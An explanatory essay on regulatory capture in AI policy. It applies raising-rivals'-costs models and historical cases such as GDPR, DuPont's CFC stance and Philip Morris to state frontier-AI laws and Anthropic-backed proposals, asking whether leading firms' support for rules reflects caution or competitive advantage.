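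Salop and Scheffman's model has one dominant firm and many small rivals that take the market price as given. The rule profits the dominant firm if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost does. In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), they add that this is more likely when the rule greatly reduces what the small firms supply, barely affects the dominant firm's average cost, and leaves customers with few alternatives. They also show that the effect on everyone else is uncertain. The price can even fall if the rule makes the small firms more responsive to price changes.

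### When a fixed cost removes the rival

A fixed cost, such as an annual audit, gives neither firm a reason to produce less. As long as both stay in business, the price doesn't change and the leader's profit falls by the cost of its audit. The leader can profit from a fixed cost only if the cost drives a rival out or keeps a newcomer from entering.

Suppose the rule that adds $3 to the leader's unit cost and $9 to the rival's also requires each firm to spend $230 million a year on evaluations. The rival earns $225 million before paying for them, so it leaves. The leader then produces 28.5 million units, charges $71.50 and earns $812 million, or $582 million after the evaluations. If the evaluations had cost $220 million, the rival would have stayed and the leader would have kept $221 million. Raising the required spending by $10 million per firm thus raises the leader's profit by $361 million.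 A legislator should be suspicious if a leader insists on a particular minimum budget without explaining what the last few million dollars would buy.

Hviid and Olczak (2015) show in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that this strategy can be profitable even if the leader's fixed costs rise at least as much as its rival's. In the same market without the added unit costs, the leader would earn $900 million alone and $400 million with a rival, so it would accept up to $500 million in additional fixed costs to have the market to itself.

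Either of two identical firms could be the one that leaves, but Hviid and Olczak argue that the rival can infer that the leader plans to stay, because a firm that meant to leave would have no reason to raise everyone's costs first. The rival therefore expects the leader to produce 30 million units, the most profitable output for a firm on its own. The rival could then earn at most $225 million before fixed costs (the same figure as in the earlier example, by coincidence), so it would leave if its fixed cost were any higher than that.

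When a government consults industry about a new rule, a firm that seems to argue against its own interest may be public-spirited, or it may expect the rule to leave it with fewer competitors.

But the example assumes that a firm leaves the market as soon as it can't cover its costs. Investors have financed AI developers through years of losses, and Google and Meta can support AI work with profits from other businesses. A rival with such funding might pay for the evaluations and stay, and the leader would then have raised its own costs for nothing.

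A newcomer that hasn't yet spent the money to enter a market is easier to discourage. Even a rule that costs every firm the same can keep it out, as Denicolò (2008) shows in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*. Suppose the leader has the market to itself and a newcomer would have to spend $370 million to enter. Without a rule, the newcomer would earn $400 million, enough to recover its entry cost. If a rule added $3 to both firms' unit costs, it would earn only $361 million, so it would stay out. The leader would then earn $812 million, compared with $400 million if it had a competitor and there were no rule. It would accept a burden of up to $20 a unit to keep the newcomer out.

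### Profit for the leader and harm to the public

Under the rule that adds $3 and $9 to the two firms' costs, customers lose $152 million a year because they pay more and buy less. The rival loses $175 million and the leader gains $41 million, so society is $286 million worse off before counting any safety benefit.

Suppose each of the 40 million units sold without the rule causes an average of $5 of harm to other people, and the rule prevents all of it. The rule would then prevent $200 million of harm at a cost of $286 million, so the public would be better off without it. If the harm were $10 a unit, the rule would prevent $400 million of harm and be worth having. The leader gains the same $41 million in both cases, so a legislator can't tell from its support whether the rule is worth having.

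Daniel Carpenter and David Moss built this point into their definition of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They want anyone who alleges capture to say what the public interest requires, show that policy has moved away from it towards what the industry wants, and show that the industry intended and caused the move. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapt Carpenter's work to AI in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Their definition allows that capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Most of the AI policy experts they interviewed worried more about weak or absent rules than about excessive ones.

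Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of a regulation that is still worth having. When the harm is $10 a unit, the rule produces a net benefit of $114 million. But suppose another version would prevent the same harm while adding only $3 to each firm's costs. It would cost society $156 million and produce a net benefit of $244 million. If the leader successfully lobbied for the version that adds $9 to its rival's costs, the public would forgo $130 million in benefits each year. The law would still protect people, so its supporters could honestly defend it as better than nothing. A legislator therefore needs to compare a leader's proposal with other rules that give the same protection, as well as with having no rule.

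### Burdens that invite a law

A leading firm that would profit from a rule can't easily persuade a government that the rule is affordable, because the government knows the firm would say so whether or not it was true. But the firm can show what compliance costs by complying before it has to.

Denicolò models this with two firms and two periods. A cleaner technology costs the leader less than it costs its rival, and only the firms know whether it is cheap or expensive overall. In the first period, the leader decides whether to adopt it voluntarily. The government sees this choice and then decides whether to require the technology in the second period.

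The leader will volunteer only if three conditions hold. It must gain from the rule even if the technology is expensive. The rule must benefit society if the technology is cheap but not if it is expensive. The government must be pessimistic enough about the cost that it wouldn't regulate without new evidence. When the two firms compete by choosing quantities, the leader gains only if the rival's cost rises by more than twice as much as the leader's, as in the table above.

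The outcome depends on how much the leader values the second period, which may last longer than the first. If it values the second period too little, it never volunteers. If it values the period somewhat more, it volunteers only when the technology is cheap, and the government correctly responds with a rule. If it values the period enough, it sometimes volunteers even when the technology is expensive. The government can then no longer tell from the burden that the technology is cheap, so it regulates only some of the time, and sometimes imposes a rule that costs society more than it is worth. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, this can happen only when the second period counts at least 1.65 times as much as the first.

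In Denicolò's model, the leading firm cares only about profit, and the government wants only what is best for society. The burden can still show the government what compliance costs, but not whether the leader is careful. An AI company that admits evaluators could likewise show that a firm like itself can afford the practice. It would not show that a smaller firm could afford it or that the danger justifies it.

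Two other models also link innovation to regulation. In a 2002 paper by Robert Innes and Joseph Bial, a firm that develops a better environmental technology may do more than the law requires so that the regulator will set a stricter standard for its competitors. In Steven Puller's 2006 model, the regulator bases future standards on what firms' innovations have made possible. This discourages innovation because the innovator will face a stricter standard itself, but it can also encourage innovation because rivals may find that standard even harder to meet.

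Showing that compliance is cheap can also backfire. In *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, a firm with low compliance costs can take a few modest steps and look like the rest of its industry, so it may still get flexible treatment if regulation comes. More ambitious steps reduce the risk of regulation further, but they reveal that the firm could afford to do more and may make it a target. A firm may therefore hide how easily it could comply, even if it would willingly do more if it were treated like other firms.

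### Burdens that keep a law away

A company can also accept a burden in the hope of avoiding a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in 2000. In their theory, people who want regulation have to spend time and money organising, so the industry can offer enough voluntary improvement that a campaign isn't worth the trouble.

Suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to its supporters, but campaigning for it would cost them $30 million, leaving a gain of $70 million. If the industry offers voluntary measures worth $75 million to them, they are better off accepting. The industry is better off too, provided the measures cost it less than the law would have. The public gets less protection than under the law, but supporters save the cost of the campaign. If campaigning became cheaper, the industry would have to offer more.

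In the same year, Stefan Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell published a model of two firms that sell products of different quality. The high-quality firm can commit to a level of quality before the government sets a minimum standard, which leads the government to set a weaker standard than it otherwise would. A leader's early commitment can therefore leave the public worse off, even though the leader does more than any other firm.

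Denicolò points out that a firm trying to forestall regulation would prefer no strict law, whereas a firm hoping to raise its rivals' costs, as in his explanation, welcomes the law and may lobby for it. But an attempt to forestall regulation can fail or only weaken the law that follows, so a firm that took on a burden before a law passed didn't necessarily want the law. Denicolò thinks his explanation better fits the oil company Arco and the chemical company DuPont, which both called for stricter rules.

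### How likely the law has to be

The two-firm market gives a rough idea of when lobbying alone could justify a self-imposed burden. Suppose the leader accepts the $3 burden and legislators decide immediately whether to impose the rule that would add $9 to its rival's costs. The leader gains $41 million a year if they do and loses $76 million a year if they don't. If p is the probability of the law, the burden pays when

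41p > 76(1 − p), or p > 76/117

The leader therefore needs about a 65% chance that the law will pass. If the chance is lower, the leader needs some other reason to accept the burden, such as concern for safety or a reward from customers.

This assumes that the law has no chance unless the leader acts first. If it would pass 30% of the time anyway, the leader might collect the $41 million without bearing any burden alone, so acting first would be worthwhile only if it raised the law's chance to about 75%. Other rewards reduce the required chance. If customers' trust returned $50 million of the $76 million while the leader bore the burden alone, a 39% chance would be enough. A larger disadvantage for the rival would also help. If the rule added $12 to the rival's costs, the leader's gain would rise to $84 million, and a chance of just under 48% would be enough.

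Timing matters even more, because in Denicolò's model the leader bears the burden first and gains from the law later. If the leader bears the burden alone for a year and legislators are then certain to pass the law, the law has to last about 22 months for the leader to recover its $76 million. If they might not pass it, the chance of passage the leader needs to break even depends on how long the law would last and whether the leader can drop the burden after the first year. The table ignores interest and again assumes that the law has no chance unless the leader acts first.

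| Time the law would last | Chance needed if the leader can drop the burden | Chance needed if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 93% | 97% |
| 5 years | 37% | 78% |
| 10 years | 19% | 71% |

A leading firm that can drop the burden after a year needs only a 19% chance of a ten-year law to break even, because it risks losing $76 million once for the chance to gain $41 million a year for a decade. If it has to keep the burden even if no law passes, it risks losing $76 million every year and needs a 71% chance. A burden that a firm can't drop is therefore better evidence against a lobbying motive.

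The percentages come from an invented market, but an investor or legislator can use the same method with better estimates of what the company lost by acting alone, what it would gain from a law, how long the loss and gain would each last, and how much the company's action improved the law's chances. The last is probably the hardest to estimate, because legislators rarely say which company's example persuaded them and may have several reasons for supporting a bill.

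### What would tell the motives apart

The best natural experiment for testing a firm's motives is a period when a law has little chance of passing. A firm that took on a burden to help impose it on rivals, or to forestall a law, no longer advances either aim by keeping it and would save money by dropping it. A careful firm might keep it. An opportunistic firm might also keep it if customers or recruits would punish it for stopping, so the evidence is best when the burden brings the firm little publicity or business. The period also has to be long enough for the firm to give up hope of a law, since a law that would last ten years can be worth waiting for.

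A serious bill gives observers more to compare. The table shows what a firm would do if it acted on each motive alone.

| Situation | Wants safety | Wants to raise rivals' costs | Wants to forestall a strict law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law is likely | Keeps the burden if it can afford to | Drops it | Drops it |
| A strict bill would cost rivals far more | Supports it if the protection is worth having | Supports it | Opposes or weakens it |
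| An amendment cuts rivals' costs without reducing protection | Still supports the bill | Opposes the amendment | Still opposes the bill |

Whom a firm tells about a burden can also hint at its motive. Customers have to know about the burden before they can reward it, but a firm that hopes to influence regulation needs only the government to notice. If a company describes an expensive internal process to officials and never mentions it to customers, it is probably not looking for sales. It may still be acting out of caution, since officials might need the information to write a good law.

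Whether a leader shares its methods is better evidence of its motive. DuPont held patents on the substitutes its competitors would need under stricter rules, so it could profit from their difficulty in complying. Anthropic published the design of its cheaper safety filters, which other developers can copy. In the two-firm market, if shared methods reduced the rival's added cost from $9 to $5, the leader would earn $387 million under the rule, less than the $400 million it earned with no rule. A leader that wanted the rule only to hurt its rival would therefore have kept its methods secret. But a company that publishes one method may still support another rule to hurt its rivals, if it expects a much larger advantage from that rule.

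Legislators can create a similar test by offering an amendment that lowers rivals' costs without reducing the public's protection. For example, a public fund could pay part of a smaller firm's evaluation costs. If this reduced the rival's added cost from $9 to $3, the leader's profit under the law would fall from $441 million to $361 million. An opportunistic leader would then prefer no law, which would leave it with $400 million. A careful leader that valued the protection at more than $39 million a year would still want the bill to pass. An opportunistic leader could praise the amended bill in public and lobby against it in private, so legislators would have to watch the company's lobbying as well as its chief executive's statements.

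## What earlier regulation did to large and small firms

A firm that asks for a rule profits from it mainly when the rule costs its rivals much more. AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured this effect well, but economists have studied European privacy law and the compliance work of American employers. In some older cases, a leading company backed rules for its own industry.

### Privacy law and the web's suppliers

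The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits what companies anywhere may do with personal data about people in the EU. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. The law affected most websites because they use outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos, and many of those vendors collect personal data.

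For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made the visitor appear to be in France. A week after the GDPR took effect, the average site had dropped about two of its 14.5 vendors, and sites tended to keep the big ones. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' percentage market shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal firms score 5,000. The score rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Without Google and Facebook, it would have fallen by 6%.

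When sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one, they kept Google's 98.9% of the time. High compliance costs at small vendors can't easily explain such a sudden change, because the websites made the choice. A site can share legal responsibility for a vendor's violations, so a site owner who can't inspect vendors may feel safer with a well-known one. A bank that is responsible for its AI supplier's mistakes would have the same reason to choose a leading developer, even if a smaller one complied just as well.

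Much of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, when the sites used as many vendors as before and overall concentration had returned to its old level. Among the large categories, only advertising, which regulators watched most closely, still had a noticeable increase in concentration, at 6.3%. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so some sites may have relaxed. Johnson and colleagues also warn that the later figures partly reflect the industry's ordinary growth.

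Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 sites from a year before the law took effect to six months after. Google's market share rose by only 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%. Its share rose by 1.4 points in analytics, from 39%, and by 0.4 points in advertising, but fell by 1.1 points in video and audio players.

Peukert and colleagues found that their concentration score rose by 1.7%, a tenth of the other estimate. The two results are closer in absolute terms, with a rise of 16 points from 951 in their study and 25 points from 146 in the other. Their starting score is much higher because they treat all of Google's services as one firm. They also observed the sites from California, where a visitor might see less of a European law's effect.

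Both teams found that Google, the market leader, gained share while the market shrank. Its services received about 2.5% fewer contacts from websites than before, so its larger share didn't necessarily bring a larger profit. Neither team could tell whether Google's profit rose, because they counted connections between companies, not payments.

### The apps that disappeared

Market shares among surviving firms don't show how many others closed or never started. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter after GDPR took effect. The number of available apps fell by about a third during 2018, and the number of new ones per quarter fell by 47%.

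The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of all usage, so users lost little when they disappeared. The drop in new apps matters more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

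A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes most of the departures to Google. In December 2017 the company announced that it would remove apps that didn't meet a minimum technical standard, which led to the first large removal of apps in the store's ten years. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March, eight weeks before the law took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable fall.

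The figure for departures is open to a strong objection, because Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group of apps to compare with. Over the following year 42% of apps by EU developers left the store, as did 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. Either the law affected developers everywhere or something else caused the departures.

The objection is weaker against the figure for new apps, because they also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out did not affect. That fall may reflect a maturing app business, but in a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law therefore probably discouraged small developers, though by less than the headline figures imply.

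### Which size of firm pays most

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that the smallest firms did not spend the largest share of their wages on compliance, which suggests that compliance is not mainly a fixed cost. They used payroll data from about 1.2 million American workplaces between 2002 and 2014. They rated how far each of 19,636 work tasks involves complying with rules, then used each employer's mix of occupations to estimate the share of its wages spent on such work. The average share was between 1.3% and 3.3%, depending on how broadly they defined compliance.

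The share of wages that firms spend on compliance is lowest for the smallest firms, rises until a firm has around 500 employees, and then falls. Firms near the peak spend a share about 47% higher than the smallest firms and 18% higher than the largest. If the smallest spent 1% of wages, for example, those near the peak would spend about 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%.

Trebbi and colleagues found two causes of this pattern. Many American rules exempt small businesses, so a firm must follow more of them as it grows. Large firms save money by giving compliance work to specialists, which a firm with 500 employees can less easily afford. They found no sign that differences in how inspectors treat small and large firms explained the pattern.

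A developer with annual revenue of $500 million might have around 360 employees, which would put it close to the peak. An exemption for start-ups wouldn't help it, and it would lack the specialists of a company like Anthropic. A legislator worried about competition should therefore pay most attention to companies just behind the leaders, which may get less sympathy than very small start-ups.

However, the data cover the routine wages of existing firms and don't separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system. They also leave out firms that this cost kept from starting, such as the German developers who shelved their apps.

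### Leaders that backed rules on their own industry

These averages don't show what happens when a leading firm helps to choose the rule. The Chicago meatpackers are an early example. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's slaughterhouses, and customers turned away from American meat. Large packers such as Armour and Swift knew the value of federal inspection, which since 1891 had helped them sell pork to suspicious European governments. They still fought a bill to extend inspection until Congress dropped a fee on each animal and a requirement to print the date on cans.

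Taxpayers paid for the inspectors instead, at $3 million a year. The big packers had to clean up their plants, and so did smaller rivals that sold across state lines, which paid more per animal for the same improvements. The federal law didn't cover butchers who sold only within their own state. The public was safer from visibly diseased meat, but for most of the century inspectors relied on sight, touch and smell, so they couldn't detect bacteria. AI companies would get a similar bargain if taxpayers funded the evaluators whose approval made their models easier to sell.

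DuPont stood to gain from the rules it supported. It made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. After years of opposing regulation, it supported international limits in 1986, a year before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, only 2% of the company's revenue, and its chemists were working on substitutes that would sell for several times the price.

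DuPont's behaviour was less consistent than a plot would suggest. In early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts in CFCs. Later that month a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was thinning over populated regions, and within two weeks DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether. It then spent several hundred million dollars on substitutes. Large rivals had to invest in substitutes too, and Britain's ICI was producing the main new refrigerant about as early as DuPont. Producers without such research had less to sell once the ban took effect.

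Limits on output also made the remaining CFCs more valuable, and officials expected producers to make billions of dollars in extra profit. Congress responded with a tax that took some of it. The public still benefited. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that protecting the ozone layer will prevent more than 400 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

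The American toy-safety law of 2008 had smaller benefits and a clumsier design. In 2007 Mattel had recalled more than 2 million toys with lead paint, part of a series of recalls that cost it about $110 million, or 2% of its revenue. It then supported compulsory testing. The law required independent laboratories to test children's products, but a manufacturer could use its own laboratory if it protected the laboratory's staff from pressure. Mattel won approval for its laboratories in 2009, but this option was useless to people who made wooden toys at home.

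Suppose testing a new toy costs $2,000. A company that sells a million pays a fifth of a cent per toy, while a craftsman who sells 200 pays $10 per toy. After small makers protested, Congress amended the law almost unanimously in 2011. The amendment let businesses with sales of up to $1 million skip some outside tests on products made in small batches, but not the test for lead paint. Toy recalls fell from 172 in 2008 to 38 in 2012, and those involving lead fell from 19 to three. Greater care after the scandal probably explains part of the fall. The amendment shows that much of the burden on small firms had been unnecessary.

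Philip Morris had the clearest competitive motive for supporting regulation. Its cigarettes had about half of the American market when Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009. The company had supported such a law for years and had negotiated over it with an anti-smoking group. Its main competitors, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed the law, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers, and the law required the agency's permission for any new cigarette unless it was much like one already on sale in 2007.

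The agency's fees were less one-sided, because companies pay them largely according to market share. Total fees rose from $235 million in 2010 to $712 million in 2019, and Philip Morris paid the most. But a small firm that wanted to launch a new product faced review costs that weren't scaled to its sales.

Philip Morris doesn't seem to have strengthened its position much. By 2023 its share of cigarette sales was about 47%, slightly lower than when the law passed. The most serious new competition came from e-cigarettes, which the agency didn't bring under the law until 2016. Philip Morris's parent company paid $12.8 billion for a 35% stake in the e-cigarette maker Juul in 2018 and lost nearly all of that money. The share of adults who smoke fell from about 21% to 11% between 2009 and 2023, but smoking had been falling for decades, so it's hard to tell how much the law contributed to public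 health.

### Self-regulation without penalties

If laws can favour the leaders, an industry might offer to regulate itself. The American chemical industry tried this with Responsible Care. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, dates the programme to 1989 and describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image. The 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people, had done much to create that image. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe, which describes AI fairly well.

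Members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, but at first the programme had no outside checks or explicit penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that American factories have to report to compare members with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to join, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

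The programme would have looked better if judged only by its members' own progress. Lenox told a student newspaper that the whole chemical industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (The Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). A member could therefore report a reduction unrelated to the programme. Some later estimates for individual plants are worse still, with members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rising by 7% to 9% relative to that of comparable non-members.

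Joining the programme was probably most attractive to companies with the most to hide, since they gained a respectable label without changing much. Membership was therefore no sign that a company was careful. The industry's representative replied in 2002 that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. These changes addressed the weakness King and Lenox had identified, but they came more than a decade after the original programme began.

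The safety commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023 also had no penalties, so the lesson applies closely to them. It applies less to embedded evaluators, who can at least report what they find. To judge such a scheme, an official would need data on companies that stayed out as well as those that joined. Chemical plants had to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, but nothing comparable exists yet for AI.

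### How far the cases carry over to AI

Frontier AI has more strong competitors than the cigarette market had in 2009, so a leading AI firm has less to gain from a rule that removes a weak competitor. Philip Morris already had half of its market to protect, and no AI developer is in such a strong position. The tobacco case may therefore overstate how much a leading AI firm could benefit from regulation.

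The effect of testing on the cost of entry differs even more between toys and frontier AI. A toymaker with $5,000 of tools and ten designs would pay $20,000 for testing at $2,000 a toy, four times the cost of the tools. A newcomer at the frontier might need $5 billion for computing, and $200 million of evaluation would add only 4% to that. The toy case is therefore a poor guide to competition at the frontier, but a good one for a firm that spends $3 million adapting someone else's model, because even six evaluators, at $3 million, would double its costs.

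An AI law could give one developer an advantage like DuPont's by requiring a safeguard that only that developer had mastered. If the law instead required a result, such as blocking a certain share of attacks, competitors would be free to achieve it by other methods.

Open-weight models have no close parallel in these industries. A toy maker can test a toy before selling it, and a meatpacker can let an inspector into the plant. But a developer that has released a model's weights can't monitor every copy or recall the model, so a rule requiring continuous monitoring could amount to a ban. Such a ban would remove a cheap competitor to the leaders' products, as the American Conservative suspects. An open-weight developer could comply much more easily with a rule requiring a test before release, provided it could pay for the test.

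Foreign developers could also ignore the rule. After the CFC ban, smugglers brought so much of the gas through Miami that customs officials reportedly ranked it second only to cocaine in value. Copying a model is far easier than shipping a cylinder. The privacy law gives some reason to think foreign developers might comply anyway, since Peukert and colleagues found that even websites outside the EU with no European audience used fewer vendors after it took effect. Companies sometimes follow a large market's rules everywhere because that is simpler than maintaining two versions, but a developer that gives its model away has less to lose by staying out of that market.

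The cases also differ in who gets hurt. Bad meat and lead paint injure a seller's own customers or their children, so the leading firm gets some reward for safety even without a law. Hardly anyone would have paid extra for a refrigerator to protect a stranger from skin cancer, and DuPont would have lost sales by withdrawing CFCs while others kept making them. AI does both kinds of harm. A business will pay for an agent that doesn't delete its files, but it has much less reason to pay for a model that won't help a stranger build a weapon. For harms to strangers, a careful company has good reason to ask for a law even if it would also hurt competitors.

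## Who would pay under the AI rules that leading firms support

To find out who would pay under an AI bill, a reader can look for six things in its text:

- which developers the rule covers, and whether the threshold depends on computing power, revenue or something else
- whether the costs are fixed or grow with a company's sales or the harm it causes
- who tests or certifies the developer, and who pays for that
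- whether obeying the rule protects a company from lawsuits
- whether a federal rule would replace stricter state laws
- whether a developer of open-weight models could comply

### Three state laws with the same thresholds

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share two thresholds. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The same figures appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and AGORA's copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A firm with revenue of exactly $500 million, like the smaller firm in the earlier examples, would therefore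 not count as a large frontier developer and would escape most of the duties.

The computing threshold already exempts most start-ups. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. That cost will fall as chips improve, so more companies will cross the threshold.

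Companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law is less clear about a company that retrains someone else's open-weight model. Its definitions count the computing used for later modifications, and a court might add this to the computing the original developer used. A start-up that spent $3 million adapting a very large model could then become a frontier developer, although it would have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

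The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, as well as some smaller models distilled from larger ones, JD Supra reports. An amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, so that a developer now risks $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million each time after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final law also dropped outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final law in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026).

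The choice between a spending test and a revenue test matters most for laboratories that spend heavily and sell little. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* gives Safe Superintelligence as an example of a company that a research-spending test would cover. Under a revenue test, such a laboratory could train one of the world's most capable models and still avoid most of the duties. Avoiding them would help it compete with the leaders, but a model's danger doesn't depend on how much money its developer makes.

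California's legislators saw this problem. They wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" but also wrote that those companies' models might become dangerous and need further legislation. From 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year.

### What the duties cost

New York and Illinois require large developers to produce much the same safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports as California's SB 53 does. All three laws also require them to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The deadline for reporting a serious incident is 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Developers below the revenue threshold have to report incidents and publish basic facts about new models.

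Illinois also requires an annual outside audit from 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, so Accenture's joint business with Anthropic might disqualify it from auditing Anthropic. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises.

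A $2 million audit would cost a firm just above the threshold 0.4% of its revenue, and Anthropic 0.003%. That is too little to drive the smaller firm out of business.

The auditor checks only whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. A more ambitious framework gives a developer more ways to fail, and it may have to pay a fine if it does. Both careful and opportunistic firms therefore have a reason to promise less.

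Small drafting choices can still shift costs from leaders to smaller firms. Illinois charges each large developer a "pro rata share" of the cost of running the law but doesn't specify what the share depends on. Suppose the cost is $10 million, five developers have revenue of $60 billion each, and a sixth has $600 million. The smallest firm would pay about $1.67 million, or 0.28% of its revenue, if the cost were split equally, but only about $20,000 if it were split in proportion to revenue. New York has a similar clause.

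The fines are also a smaller share of revenue for the leading firms. Illinois and New York can fine a large developer up to $3 million for each repeated violation, which is 0.6% of revenue for a firm near the threshold and 0.004% for Anthropic. A maximum of 4% of worldwide revenue, as in Europe's privacy law, would be about $2.7 billion for Anthropic.

None of the three laws exempts open-weight models. They define deploying a model to include letting others copy or modify it, so a developer that publishes a model's weights has to publish the same reports as one that sells access, which it can do before release. Reporting incidents may even be easier for the open-weight developer, because the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and it can't see what most people do with their copies. The American Conservative's suspicion that regulation would target freely downloadable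 models doesn't fit these laws well.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Anthropic supported all three, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary from a government technology supplier, also names OpenAI as a supporter of the Illinois law. Leading firms may well have liked these laws because they were cheap to comply with, but such laws do little to raise rivals' costs.

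### Rules that protect companies from lawsuits

In September 2026, California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate AI auditors but don't require any company to buy an audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the laws' sponsors, said the industry shouldn't "grade its own homework", CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. The laws create a register of auditors and a higher, voluntary tier of state-approved ones, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on clients if a business relationship would compromise their judgement.

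One of the laws also allows an audit to help reduce a company's legal liability, which could benefit large firms more. In the earlier liability example, Anthropic faced expected claims of $136 million a year and a firm with revenue of $500 million faced $1 million. If a $2 million audit reduced each company's expected claims by a tenth, Anthropic would buy it because it would save $13.6 million, but the smaller firm would save only $100,000 and would not buy it.

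A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer that published a safety protocol avoid liability for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. If the protocol cost $5 million a year and halved a company's expected claims, Anthropic would gain $63 million a year, while the smaller firm would lose $4.5 million. The public would also lose the right to compensation for many careless accidents. This bill fits the idea of capture better than the three state laws do.

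Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a particular new technology tend to entrench incumbents and displace long-standing legal principles. The liability bill would do both. By contrast, people can still sue developers under ordinary law with the New York and Illinois laws and SB 53 in place. The New York and Illinois laws expressly preserve existing legal duties and remedies, and SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for downstream harm, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains.

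### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposals would burden developers much more than the state laws do. In June 2026 he asked for compulsory outside tests of models above a computing threshold, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. In November he extended risk assessments to training and internal use, and added embedded evaluators, a wait of 60 to 90 days, and a power to stop training or use when safeguards fall behind. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that either government agencies or licensed private organisations would do the testing.

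If Congress used only a computing threshold, as in the June proposal, a start-up with no revenue would have to comply if it had spent $140 million on computing to reach 10²⁶ operations. Employing six evaluators, at a total of $3 million a year, would add about 2% to that spending. An evaluation programme on Anthropic's scale, at $200 million, would more than double it. Legislators therefore need to know how much testing the law would require, as well as who would have to do it.

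Leading AI firms already test their models before release, as thezvi points out, so a basic testing requirement would add little work for them and fall mainly on companies that skip tests. thezvi also doubts that a legislator could define a risk report that would be hard for a company like xAI or Meta to game. A weak version of these rules could therefore create paperwork for every company and provide little protection.

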